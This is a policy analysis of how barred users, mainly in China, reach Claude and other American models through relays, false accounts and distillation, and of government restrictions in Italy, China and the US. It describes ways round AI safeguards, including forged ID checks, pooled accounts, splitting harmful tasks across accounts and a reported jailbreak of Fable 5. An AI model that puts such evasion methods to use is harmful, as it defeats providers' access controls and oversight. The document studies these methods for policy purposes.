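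Enforcing this rule is harder than checking a location, because a phone number and a billing address don't reveal a company's shareholders. *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026) summarises a July 2026 Financial Times report that large Chinese companies were still using Claude, according to people familiar with the matter. Ant Financial, a payments company, had given employees corporate accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions used through VPNs. Other companies had reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries that were customers of cloud platforms, including Microsoft's.

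Personal subscribers are individuals, so they have no shareholders for Anthropic to check. When a customer signs up through a cloud company, Anthropic depends on that company to find out who owns the customer. Anthropic has responded by looking for technical signs that an account's users are in China and by trying to shut down relays.

### Photo-ID and selfie checks

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking selected users for a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie, according to Qian. Certain uses of Claude, or warning signs on an account, trigger the request. The check ties the account to a real person's ID, which a rented phone number can't do.

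Qian writes that sellers can get past the identity check by using AI to forge documents and faces, or that recruiters can pay people in poorer countries to pass it themselves. She gives no figures for how often either happens with Claude. As a precedent, she cites a scheme that identified people by scanning their irises, where dealers sold scans of people in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30.

If an identity for Claude cost the same, the burden on a relay would depend on how long each account survived:

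identity cost per customer per month = price of the identity ÷ (customers sharing the account × months the account lasts)

With ten customers and an account that lasts three months, the cost is $1. If Anthropic closes the account after three days, the cost rises to $30. The check is therefore much more effective when Anthropic finds misused accounts quickly, and when it can recognise a face it has already turned away.

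An ID check has the same limitation as the Swedish self-exclusion register, which blocks an identity but doesn't verify who is using the site. It also creates a new harm for the people recruited to pass it, because buyers can reuse their faces and documents to open fraudulent bank accounts in their names.

### The relay supply chain

Qian found that few people in the relay market do more than one or two jobs, and that most never deal directly with each other. Account sellers open or acquire accounts in bulk, with help from the dealers in phone numbers and cards. Relay operators pool these accounts and spread customers' requests across them. Resellers buy access wholesale and sell it in smaller amounts. The customers include students, professors, hobbyists, software developers and companies.

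When a developer in Shanghai asks Claude a question through a relay, the relay forwards it under one of its own accounts, registered abroad, and sends back the answer. The developer pays the relay in yuan and doesn't need a VPN or a foreign card.

The sponsors of one free relay program illustrate this division of labour. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026), an article on research by the security firm Team Cymru, reports that the program's web page listed 26 commercial sponsors. Fifteen sold access to AI models through relays, seven sold connections through household internet addresses, and two sold accounts.

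Resellers operate fairly openly. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its about 30 tenants sold access to American models.

If Anthropic suspends an account, the operator uses another from the pool. If a hosting company removes the server, the operator can set up another with the same accounts and customers. If the operator gives up, the account sellers can supply somebody else, and the customers move to another relay. Qian says a replacement can be running within hours. An unlicensed casino survives in much the same way by moving to a new web address. But a casino can rent games from many studios, whereas a relay has nothing to sell without accounts, which only the provider and its partners can issue.

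Accounts of the trade disagree about whether it is illegal. The Financial Times reported that the Chinese companies it described had broken Anthropic's terms but no American or Chinese law. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) calls the resellers' business illegal. *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (Chainalysis, 2026) attributes the ban on Chinese users to the US government, but Anthropic's notice bases the ban on its terms of service. A customer who hides his location is therefore mainly breaking a contract, except during the period in June 2026 when a US order restricted Anthropic's newest models. Sellers who use stolen cards or forged documents are committing crimes. Chinese law requires AI services to register, which most relays have not done, and China's security ministry has warned developers about relays, according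 to *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026).

### Why relays are cheaper than the official service

Providers charge for API use by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. Relays usually charge 1 yuan for tokens that cost $1 from Anthropic, according to Qian. At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, that is about 14% of the official price.

Some offers are much lower. Vectoral, a fraud-detection company, found a package that offered $3,333 of official Anthropic credit for 425 yuan (about $61), less than 2% of the official price, according to an extract posted by skybrian in *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*. Vectoral gives the rate as $0.13 per dollar of credit, but these figures give 0.13 *yuan*. The package appeared on a price-comparison site, and the market also has affiliate programmes, as gambling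 does.

Relays can charge so little because their operators rarely pay full price. They use the free credit that providers give new accounts, buy other people's unused quota, or obtain discounts meant for companies and universities. They also split flat-rate subscriptions, which can cost less than the same use bought through the API. As a hypothetical example, suppose a $200 monthly plan allows use that would cost $2,000 through the API. An operator who divides it among ten customers at $30 each collects $300 and makes $100, while each customer gets $200 worth of use for $30.

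Other accounts come from fraud. Some sellers pay with stolen cards, or reverse the payment after using the service (Willison 2026). Others steal the keys that identify a paying customer to the API. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for such credentials and victims with fraudulent cloud charges in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Qian could not establish how much of the relay supply comes from fraud.

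Some people also search for AI servers that their owners have left open by mistake. Vectoral put 14 decoy servers online in late October 2026 and received 426,832 requests from 11,312 internet addresses in four weeks, according to *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026). Only about 6% of those addresses asked a model to generate anything. Most requests just checked what was there, so the total greatly overstates how many people were trying to use the models.

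The advertised discount can also exaggerate what customers save. Providers charge much less for text that a model has just processed, which matters for programmers because their tools send the same files repeatedly. A relay that keeps switching accounts loses this saving. Suppose 90% of a customer's text is repeated and the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for it. The provider's bill is then 19% of the full rate. A relay that charges 14% of the full rate for all text advertises an 86% discount, but it is only about a quarter cheaper than the provider.

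### What relay customers risk

A relay operator can keep a copy of everything that passes through the server, including customers' code, private documents and Claude's answers. Some Chinese developers told Qian that selling these logs is the operators' main business and that they offer cheap access only to attract customers. Collections of Claude's answers with no clear origin circulate online, but Qian could not verify that operators sell logs systematically or to whom. Customers also risk fraud or blackmail if their prompts leak.

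Customers can't see which model is answering them, either. An operator can charge for an expensive model, send the request to a cheap one and keep the difference. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They identified 17 relay services in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested three in depth in late 2025, not all 17, as Qian reports. They requested eight OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models from each and compared the answers with those from the official services.

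Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the worst results. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the official service got 83.8% right, while all three relays got about 37%. The relays probably hadn't substituted another model, because a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models, identified the genuine Gemini model at all three. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the operators had reduced how much the model reasons before answering, to save money.

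There is separate evidence that relays substitute models. Of the 24 combinations of relay and model, 11 failed the fingerprint test. In a trial with known models, the test wrongly flagged 3% of honest services, so error would explain about one of the 11 failures. At one relay, the model offered as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini resembled a small open-weight model from China.

Some matches are less convincing. At two relays, the model offered as GPT-5 also resembled a small open-weight model, but it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. A model that small is very unlikely to come so close. The fingerprint may have been wrong, or the relays may have sent different requests to different models.

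Paying more did not reliably get customers better answers, though 24 cases are too few to rule out a modest link. Customers would also struggle to get their money back, because the operators of 15 of the 17 services did not clearly identify themselves and four of the services have since closed.

The audit covered relays that academics used, and it did not include Claude. Relays that sell Claude at a few per cent of the official price may be worse, since they have more reason to save money on each answer.

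Coding tools face a further danger because they can run commands included in a model's answer. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that researchers tested 28 paid and 400 free services that route requests to AI models. One paid and eight free services inserted malicious code into the replies. Many such services are legitimate and unconnected to barred countries, so the rate among relays that serve those countries could be higher or lower than 2%.

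### How many relays there are

Team Cymru and Chainalysis have measured the relay market, and both sell products that help customers deal with such threats. Team Cymru sells threat intelligence based on internet traffic, and Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency and complying with cryptocurrency regulations.

Team Cymru scanned the internet for relays and confirmed 10,867 in eight days. Its count later rose to more than 80,000, but the firm had kept searching, and a relay that moves to a new address may be counted twice, so the market may not have grown eightfold. The first 10,867 were on 457 networks, and the largest hosted only about 11% of them, so nearly nine in ten would remain if that network removed all of its relays.

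The count could overstate or understate evasion. Cimpanu (2026) notes in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* that companies also use such servers for ordinary purposes, such as cutting the cost of repeated queries. But 10,809 of the first 10,867 relays ran one of two related programs, so the scan probably recognised relays by their software and missed others. Eleven of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified ran on a different family of programs.

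Team Cymru also studied the traffic of 304 relays hosted with a few American companies. More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to them, uploading about 14 terabytes and downloading more than 7 in eight days. Seventeen relays sent data straight to Anthropic, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1.

Markovic reports that the high ratio of uploaded to downloaded data could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but Team Cymru could not see the prompts or the answers. Ordinary programming could produce the same ratio, since a coding tool uploads long files and the earlier conversation with each request and often receives a short reply. Someone collecting Claude's answers to train another model would want long ones, so the ratio is weak evidence of such collection.

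Chainalysis surveyed 100 relay services and found that 40 accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, which track the value of an ordinary currency. It also found that payments from wallets with suspected links to China rose in the days after American companies released new models, though it could not confirm why. The wallet data leave out customers who pay through Chinese payment apps. They may well be the majority, since 60 of the 100 services did not accept cryptocurrency.

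### Distillation through false accounts

Some customers want Claude's answers as training material. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and AI companies routinely do it with their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude, using about 24,000 false accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

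That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic instead found the campaigns by looking for large numbers of similar prompts, sent from coordinated accounts and focused on a few abilities, such as coding. It linked the campaigns to the companies through internet addresses and other data attached to the requests. In Moonshot's case, this data matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

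Relays help hide distillation. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. Anthropic has since tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which were the most common means of gaining access.

The evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies it accused and used its findings to argue for tighter controls on computer chip exports. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic's figures measure how much the companies collected, not how much their models improved.

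In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They said that Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three companies in Anthropic's report had together extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They said the companies had used providers' APIs, cloud platforms, services that combine many models, relays, and subscriptions shared among teams of developers, and that their systems automatically switched to another route if a provider blocked one.

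Some details don't fit the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. The agencies say DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither model came out until later in 2025. DeepSeek also accounts for only about 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's count. It may have taken much more from other providers or escaped detection, but the published figures don't establish either. China's embassy had rejected a similar White House accusation in April as baseless, according to Particle.news' *White House Says China Is Running 'Industrial-Scale' Campaigns*.

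### Why there is no breach rate for AI

Researchers have estimated what share of self-excluded gamblers still gamble, but nobody has published the share of people barred from AI models who still use them, and the available figures measure other things.

| Figure | Source | What it counts | Why it isn't the number of barred users |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 80,000 | Team Cymru | Relay servers | A server may have one user or thousands |
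| More than 4,000 | Team Cymru | Addresses that used 304 relays | An office can share one address, and one person can use several |
| About 24,000 | Anthropic | False accounts used for distillation | Three companies were behind all of them |
| 21 of 92 | Zhang and colleagues | Research projects that used a relay | Some projects came from countries that aren't barred |

The first two rows can't be combined into a reliable count of barred users. The 304 relays had about 13 addresses each, and at that rate 80,000 relays would have about a million. But the 304 may be unusually busy, one customer may use several relays, and some customers aren't barred. Willison lists low prices as a motive alongside geography, and the three services in the audit also sold DeepSeek's models, which are not off limits in China. The total would also miss barred users who use their own accounts and a VPN instead of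 a relay.

It's also unclear which population to divide by. Everyone on a gambling register signed up for it, usually because they had trouble with gambling. Anthropic's ban applies to all 1.4 billion people in China, most of whom may never have wanted to use Claude. A rate for the whole country would be tiny and a poor measure of how well the ban works. The useful denominator is the number of people who would use Claude if they could, and nobody has counted them.

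Unusually high use of a model near a barred country may come partly from users in that country. Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person in the world in April 2026, and Qian suspects that users in China account for some of it. But Singapore is also rich and full of technology companies, so its figures alone can't show how much of the use comes from elsewhere.

The audit gives the closest thing to a breach rate. Zhang and colleagues started with 2024 papers from two leading AI conferences and found 92 projects whose published code used a commercial AI model through an API. Twenty-one of them (23%) used at least one relay. Most researchers with papers in the wider audit worked in places such as China, where providers restrict access. If, hypothetically, 40 of the 92 projects came from barred countries, including all 21 that used relays, just over half of the projects from those countries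 would have used one. Researchers could replace the hypothetical 40 with a real number by checking where each project's team worked.

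## What happened when governments restricted AI models by law

Providers set most of the limits on who may use frontier models, but governments have sometimes set them by law. Italy barred its population from ChatGPT in 2023, China acted against relays in 2026, and the United States briefly barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. Different people had to enforce each restriction, and they differed in what they knew about the users.

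### Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that it was blocking ChatGPT. It argued that OpenAI had no legal basis under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train its models. OpenAI shut out users in Italy, answered the authority's concerns, and reopened the service on 28 April.

OpenAI could only geo-block Italy, so Italians with existing accounts needed just a VPN to keep using them. New users in China needed a foreign phone number as well as a VPN.

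Italy's ban came without warning, so two economists used it as a natural experiment. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) tracked more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italian users' activity after the ban with the change among users in Austria and France, to remove the effect of anything that happened in all three countries. Among Italian developers who listed a company or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days, then returned to normal.

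That result rests on very few releases. The sample included roughly 960 Italians who listed an organisation, and on an average day 2.4% of such developers released something. That is about 46 releases over two days, so a 50% fall means about 23 fewer. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 10% to a fall of about 90%. Developers who listed no organisation showed no fall, and neither group became less active overall.

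Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that version with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which adds Spain and compares more than 36,000 developers over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. They found no significant change in Italian developers' overall output, and their margin of error allows for a fall of at most about 4%. Less experienced developers, those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, but that effect then shrank.

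Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down with faulty code. They cite a study in which it got 52% of 517 programming questions wrong and users missed the errors 39% of the time. Today's models are far better at programming, so a ban now would probably reduce developers' productivity more.

### How many Italians got round the ban

On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs in Italy rose 52 points more than expected from searches in other EU countries. The increase faded over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week. Google scales these points separately for each country and period, so they don't measure the share of Italians who looked for a VPN. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that about 9% more Italians than expected used the unlisted servers of an anonymity network that week, while use of its ordinary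 servers barely changed.

The searches may have faded because people had found a VPN or because they had given up. *Beyond Code* (2025), a later study of developers that also used the Italian ban, found that searches for VPNs rose during the ban and returned to their earlier level once it ended. Neither study could measure how many people in Italy were still using ChatGPT.

Without that number, researchers can't tell what the ban achieved, because people who get round it dilute its measured effect:

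measured effect = effect on people who lose access × (1 − share who get round the ban)

The 2024 results allow a fall in output of at most about 4%. Output would fall by that much if every developer used ChatGPT, losing it cut a developer's output by 10%, and 60% of developers got round the ban. But the results are also consistent with nobody getting round the ban and ChatGPT making almost no difference to output. Some developers may also have switched to tools that remained available, including a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, instead of getting round the ban.

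Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many employers forbid VPNs on work computers. Italy's ChatGPT ban may therefore have worked better in offices than at home, where nobody checks for them.

### ChatGPT in scientific papers from barred countries

The best evidence on longer restrictions comes from a study of scientists. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) estimated how often they used ChatGPT to write the abstracts of preprints (papers posted online before a journal accepts them). OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, among other countries. More than 80% of the preprints from countries without legal access came from China.

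To detect ChatGPT use, the researchers had ChatGPT polish abstracts from before its release, then trained a program to tell the original and polished versions apart. ChatGPT's early versions overused words such as "delve" and "intricate", and the program learned these and other patterns. On abstracts whose origin was known, it beat two commercial detectors, and it did not make significantly more mistakes on papers from countries without access to ChatGPT.

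By August 2023, the program flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access to ChatGPT. Some of these were false alarms, since the program also flagged 2% to 4.5% of abstracts written before ChatGPT existed. But that error rate is much smaller than the gap between the two groups, and in one of the two sets of preprints it was higher for the countries with access.

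Legal Chinese alternatives can't easily explain the gap, which appeared before the first major Chinese chatbot opened to the general public on 31 August 2023. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups of countries in the ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when it had no major public rival. But that is weak evidence, because hardly anyone had yet posted a paper written with ChatGPT.

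Higher use in China doesn't prove that the restriction had no effect. Scientists who write in a second language have more to gain from a tool that polishes English, so Chinese use might have been even higher without the restriction. To test this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still about 2 percentage points higher in the countries without access. This makes a large effect unlikely, unless Chinese scientists wanted ChatGPT much more than South Korean scientists did.

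The result may not hold outside science. A scientist can polish an abstract in a few minutes on a borrowed account, whereas a company that builds a product on a model needs access every day. Like a gambling breach rate, the measure also counts people who used ChatGPT once the same as people who used it constantly. It could therefore miss a restriction that left most scientists with occasional access but stopped them from using the model for larger tasks.

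OpenAI tightened its blocks on barred countries in July 2024 after it kept detecting API traffic from China. The relay market described in the previous section was still large two years later.

### China's action against relays in 2026

For years China only loosely enforced its ban on unapproved foreign chatbots. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, punished several website operators for offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT, according to Tech Edition's *China cracks down on unauthorised ChatGPT access on the mainland*. But resellers were still working openly in Beijing in 2026.

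The security ministry issued its warning about relays on 8 June 2026. According to a translation by Sinocism, a newsletter about China, the ministry said that some relays lacked the necessary qualifications and protected data badly, and that users' private information had leaked or been resold. It was also concerned about unauthorised transfers of data abroad (The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026)).

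Police reportedly questioned some relay operators that summer, and several services closed or shrank. Police questioning puts far more pressure on operators than closing their Anthropic accounts does, because they can replace an account within hours but can't easily escape their local police.

Public figures don't show whether fewer people used American models afterwards. Team Cymru's count of relay servers, which Markovic reported on 23 September, shows that the market survived, but there is no equivalent count from before the summer. A better test would be to scan the same servers every month and report how many still work, listing newly found ones separately.

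Even a clear fall would be hard to attribute to the police, because Anthropic was closing relay accounts during the same months. Action against relays also doesn't block access routes that don't use them, such as personal subscriptions and foreign subsidiaries.

### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, who could use it to defend computer systems.

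At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the US Commerce Department. The department uses these letters to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic had to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it didn't (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report).

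The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second allows the Commerce Department to require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

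The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method exposed nothing dangerous, and that every other model it tested, including several older ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem, but it named the models, so others could repeat its test.

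### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide that day. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Anthropic's usual checks could not have established users' citizenship. A French engineer in Chicago may have an American internet address, phone number and bank card. Anthropic had been asking selected users for photo ID since April, but an American driving licence usually doesn't show citizenship. Checking the staff of business customers was even harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) pointed out that they may reach a model through internal tools or automated programs that send requests under one company account. Anthropic could therefore know which company an account belonged to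 but not who had typed the question.

The threat of penalties made partial compliance dangerous. In an invented example, a million foreign nationals want to use Fable 5 and Anthropic can recognise 99% of them. The other 10,000 would get in, and giving each of them access could be an unlicensed export. A company following a voluntary rule can accept that error rate, but one that faces prosecution would rather turn everyone away.

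A narrower order would have been much easier to follow. The second legal power concerns particular countries, and Anthropic already refused customers in China. Lutnick's order instead covered all foreign nationals, including those of close allies. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod* that Biden administration officials had generally left foreigners inside the United States out of controls on emerging technology because they worried about the effect on American business.

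The order stopped foreigners from using the models by cutting off everyone, including permitted users, so relays had no access to resell. A breach rate would not reflect the loss to permitted users. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout.

Britain asked for an exemption from the US curbs and didn't get one. President Emmanuel Macron warned that France wouldn't buy models if "overnight, you can just flip the switch" (DW, *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns*, 2026).

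### How the order ended

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Anthropic could enforce this because it only had to check whether a customer was on the list. The same day, at the government's request, another American developer limited a new model to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials.

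The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day for users around the world. Anthropic had trained a new safety filter, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It had not found a way to check users' nationality, but the filter examines what a user asks for, so it works the same way for Americans and foreigners. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

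The order might not have survived a court challenge. The Commerce Department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on a remote server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A person who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the files that make up the model.

The department could argue that distillation makes access almost the same as handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because export rules already let foreigners in the United States receive finished programs without a licence, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from them. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. A bill then before Congress would have given the department explicit power over remote access,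 which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global (2026)). A review before the order took effect might have revealed the problem of checking nationality.

### The November 2026 rule on chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't use an American model may try to build its own, which requires advanced chips. American export controls restrict sales of these chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in data centres elsewhere. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

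This rule also restricts foreign users, but the customers are easier to spot. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for weeks, so a data centre has few such customers and signs large contracts with them. The data centre still has to find out who owns them, because a Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary in another country, just as some have used foreign subsidiaries to get access to Claude. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

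### Who had to enforce each restriction

| Restriction | Who had to enforce it | What they could see | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2023 | OpenAI | Where a visitor appeared to be | Searches for VPNs jumped; developers' overall output barely changed |
| China, 2026 | Chinese police and regulators | Relay sellers inside China | Some relays closed; the effect on use is unknown |
| United States, June 2026 | Anthropic | Location, phone number and payment card, but not nationality | Nobody could use Fable 5 for almost three weeks |
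| United States, November 2026 | Chip suppliers and data centres | Large customers, but not always their owners | Too early to tell |

OpenAI could follow Italy's order fairly easily because it depended on location, which a provider can estimate for every visitor. The order was also easy to evade, because users can disguise their location with a VPN. The American order depended on nationality, which a VPN can't change, but Anthropic had no way to check it. A rule restricting access has to depend on a characteristic that the provider can check and the user can't easily fake. Membership of a short list of approved organisations comes closest, but requiring it excludes nearly everyone.

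The Italian and American orders also put pressure on the provider. In both cases, the company changed something within a month and the government relented. Italy's ban could have worked this way even if many people had got round it, because the authority wanted OpenAI to change how it handled personal data, and OpenAI wanted its Italian users back. The companies behind DeepSeek had less reason to negotiate, having told the same authority in 2025 that European law didn't apply to them.

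China had no such leverage when it acted against relays. It wasn't asking Anthropic for anything, and Anthropic was already trying to keep Chinese users out. The relay operators had nothing to offer in return for permission to continue, because their whole business was selling access that both countries were trying to stop. Chinese police therefore have to keep finding operators for as long as customers will pay for access.

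## Which gambling enforcement measures would work for AI access

Most gambling enforcement exists because offshore operators won't turn excluded players away. The main American AI companies already refuse barred users, so a measure that reduces offshore gambling may do little to control access to their services. How well it would work for AI depends on whether the restriction applies to home or foreign users, and on the restriction's purpose.

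### Where the comparison with gambling holds

A country that bans its population from using a foreign AI model has power over the users but little over the supplier, much like Sweden with a casino in Curaçao. Large AI companies are probably easier to influence than offshore casinos, because most want to do lawful business in the country, as OpenAI did in Italy. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the government blocks, and gambling has no equivalent to this.

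Under a foreign-user restriction, the supplier is a domestic company that obeys the rule, sees every request and can be punished by the government. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a company running a model is probably the exporter when the model gives controlled information to a barred user. Civil penalties for export violations don't require intent, so a user's deception wouldn't automatically excuse the company. An American AI company can't ignore an American fine the way a casino in Curaçao can ignore a Swedish one. Heavier penalties may therefore lead it to refuse permitted users as well, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

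A relay combines the two main ways round gambling self-exclusion, the offshore casino and the borrowed identity. Like an offshore casino, it serves people whom the official provider refuses, but it looks to that provider like a permitted customer. Gambling measures mostly act on the customers' side, which for American models is largely in China, where the US government has little power.

An hour's delay can protect gamblers who excluded themselves, because they once asked for the barrier. Barred AI users did not ask for theirs, and a programmer in Shanghai who spends two hours arranging access to Claude will still want it the next day. Over 250 working days, those two hours average about half a minute a day.

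Barred users can also legally switch to open-weight models. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. If that gap holds, even a ban that nobody could evade would delay barred users' access to a given level of ability by only about three months.

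Evasion may be narrowing the gap, however. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse the Chinese company Moonshot of using data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). A later model in the same series was the best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison. Fable 5 had been available for only about three weeks in total when Moonshot presented K3 in July, so its data can have contributed only to the last stage of training. If better enforcement slowed distillation, the gap might widen and the ban would achieve more.

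### What the restriction is for

Suppose a million barred people want to use a model and a barrier stops 90% of them. The other 100,000 get in. This is useful if the aim is to reduce total use, although use may fall by less than 90% because the keenest users are the most likely to keep trying. If those 100,000 would each use the model five times as much as the average for the whole million, total use falls by only half.

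The same barrier is useless if the danger is one skilled person who could use the model to attack a power grid. With several such people, the risk depends on how many there are:

chance that at least one gets in = 1 − (share stopped)^(number of dangerous people)

If ten of the million are dangerous and the barrier has the average 90% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one gets in is 65%. Stopping 99% would lower it to about 10%. But dangerous people may be more skilled and determined than average. If each has a 50% chance of getting in, the chance that at least one does is 99.9%, and stopping more of the other people won't lower it.

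A provider worried about such a person does better to limit what the model will do for anyone, or to release it only to approved organisations. Just Security warns, however, that blanket restrictions would cripple lawful research and education, and recommends the strictest standards only for the most sensitive technologies. It also cites research in which professional testers got past models' safety defences more than 70% of the time.

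Distillation falls between these two aims because it needs a large volume of answers. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic told a US Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, or about 1,160 per account. If Anthropic had closed each account after 100 exchanges, the campaign would have needed 290,000 accounts. At $30 per identity, Qian's upper price for black-market iris scans, the cost would have risen from $750,000 to $8.7 million. A company that trains frontier models could afford this, but it might struggle to find that many identities.

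### How one account hides many people

An excluded gambler who borrows his sister's account adds one person to it, but a relay account can hide far more people. *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), in 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek), quotes a relay operator who said a single account had served dozens of people in one day.

Suppose a relay spreads 30,000 barred users over 1,000 accounts. A provider that counted misused accounts would understate the number of barred users thirtyfold. If it closed 90% of the accounts and the operator replaced them within hours, almost all of those users would still have access.

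Pooling also makes it harder to find a dangerous user. If one of 30 customers asks for help with an attack, the provider can close the account, but the operator moves all 30 to another one and the provider never learns which of them asked. Qian adds that a customer could divide a harmful task among several accounts, so that each request looks innocent.

The table shows who would have to carry out each measure.

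| Measure | Foreign-user restriction | Home-user restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership checks | The provider | The foreign provider, if it cooperates |
| Finding pooled accounts | The provider | The foreign provider, if it cooperates |
| Blocking addresses | The provider | Internet providers at home |
| Removing listings and advertisements | Mostly platforms in the barred country | Platforms that do business at home |
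| Stopping payments | Card companies and the provider, where relays pay for accounts | Banks and payment apps at home |
| Pressing suppliers and hosts | Cloud and hosting companies in many countries | Cloud companies that resell the model at home |
| Police action against relays | The barred country's government, if it wants to | The restricting government |
| Offering a lawful alternative | Makers of other models | Makers of approved models |

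### Identity and ownership checks

Like Sweden's register, Anthropic's photo and selfie check doesn't stop people from using someone else's identity. The check also causes problems for honest customers, since some have no suitable document and others don't want to hand over a copy of their passport.

Ownership checks look more promising for companies than for individuals, because there are fewer companies, they sign contracts and they usually have to register their owners somewhere. Providers disagree about which companies to refuse. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* that both companies confirmed supplying Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military, but the list restricts the Pentagon's purchases, not AI companies' sales, so the Singapore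 units were not evading American law.

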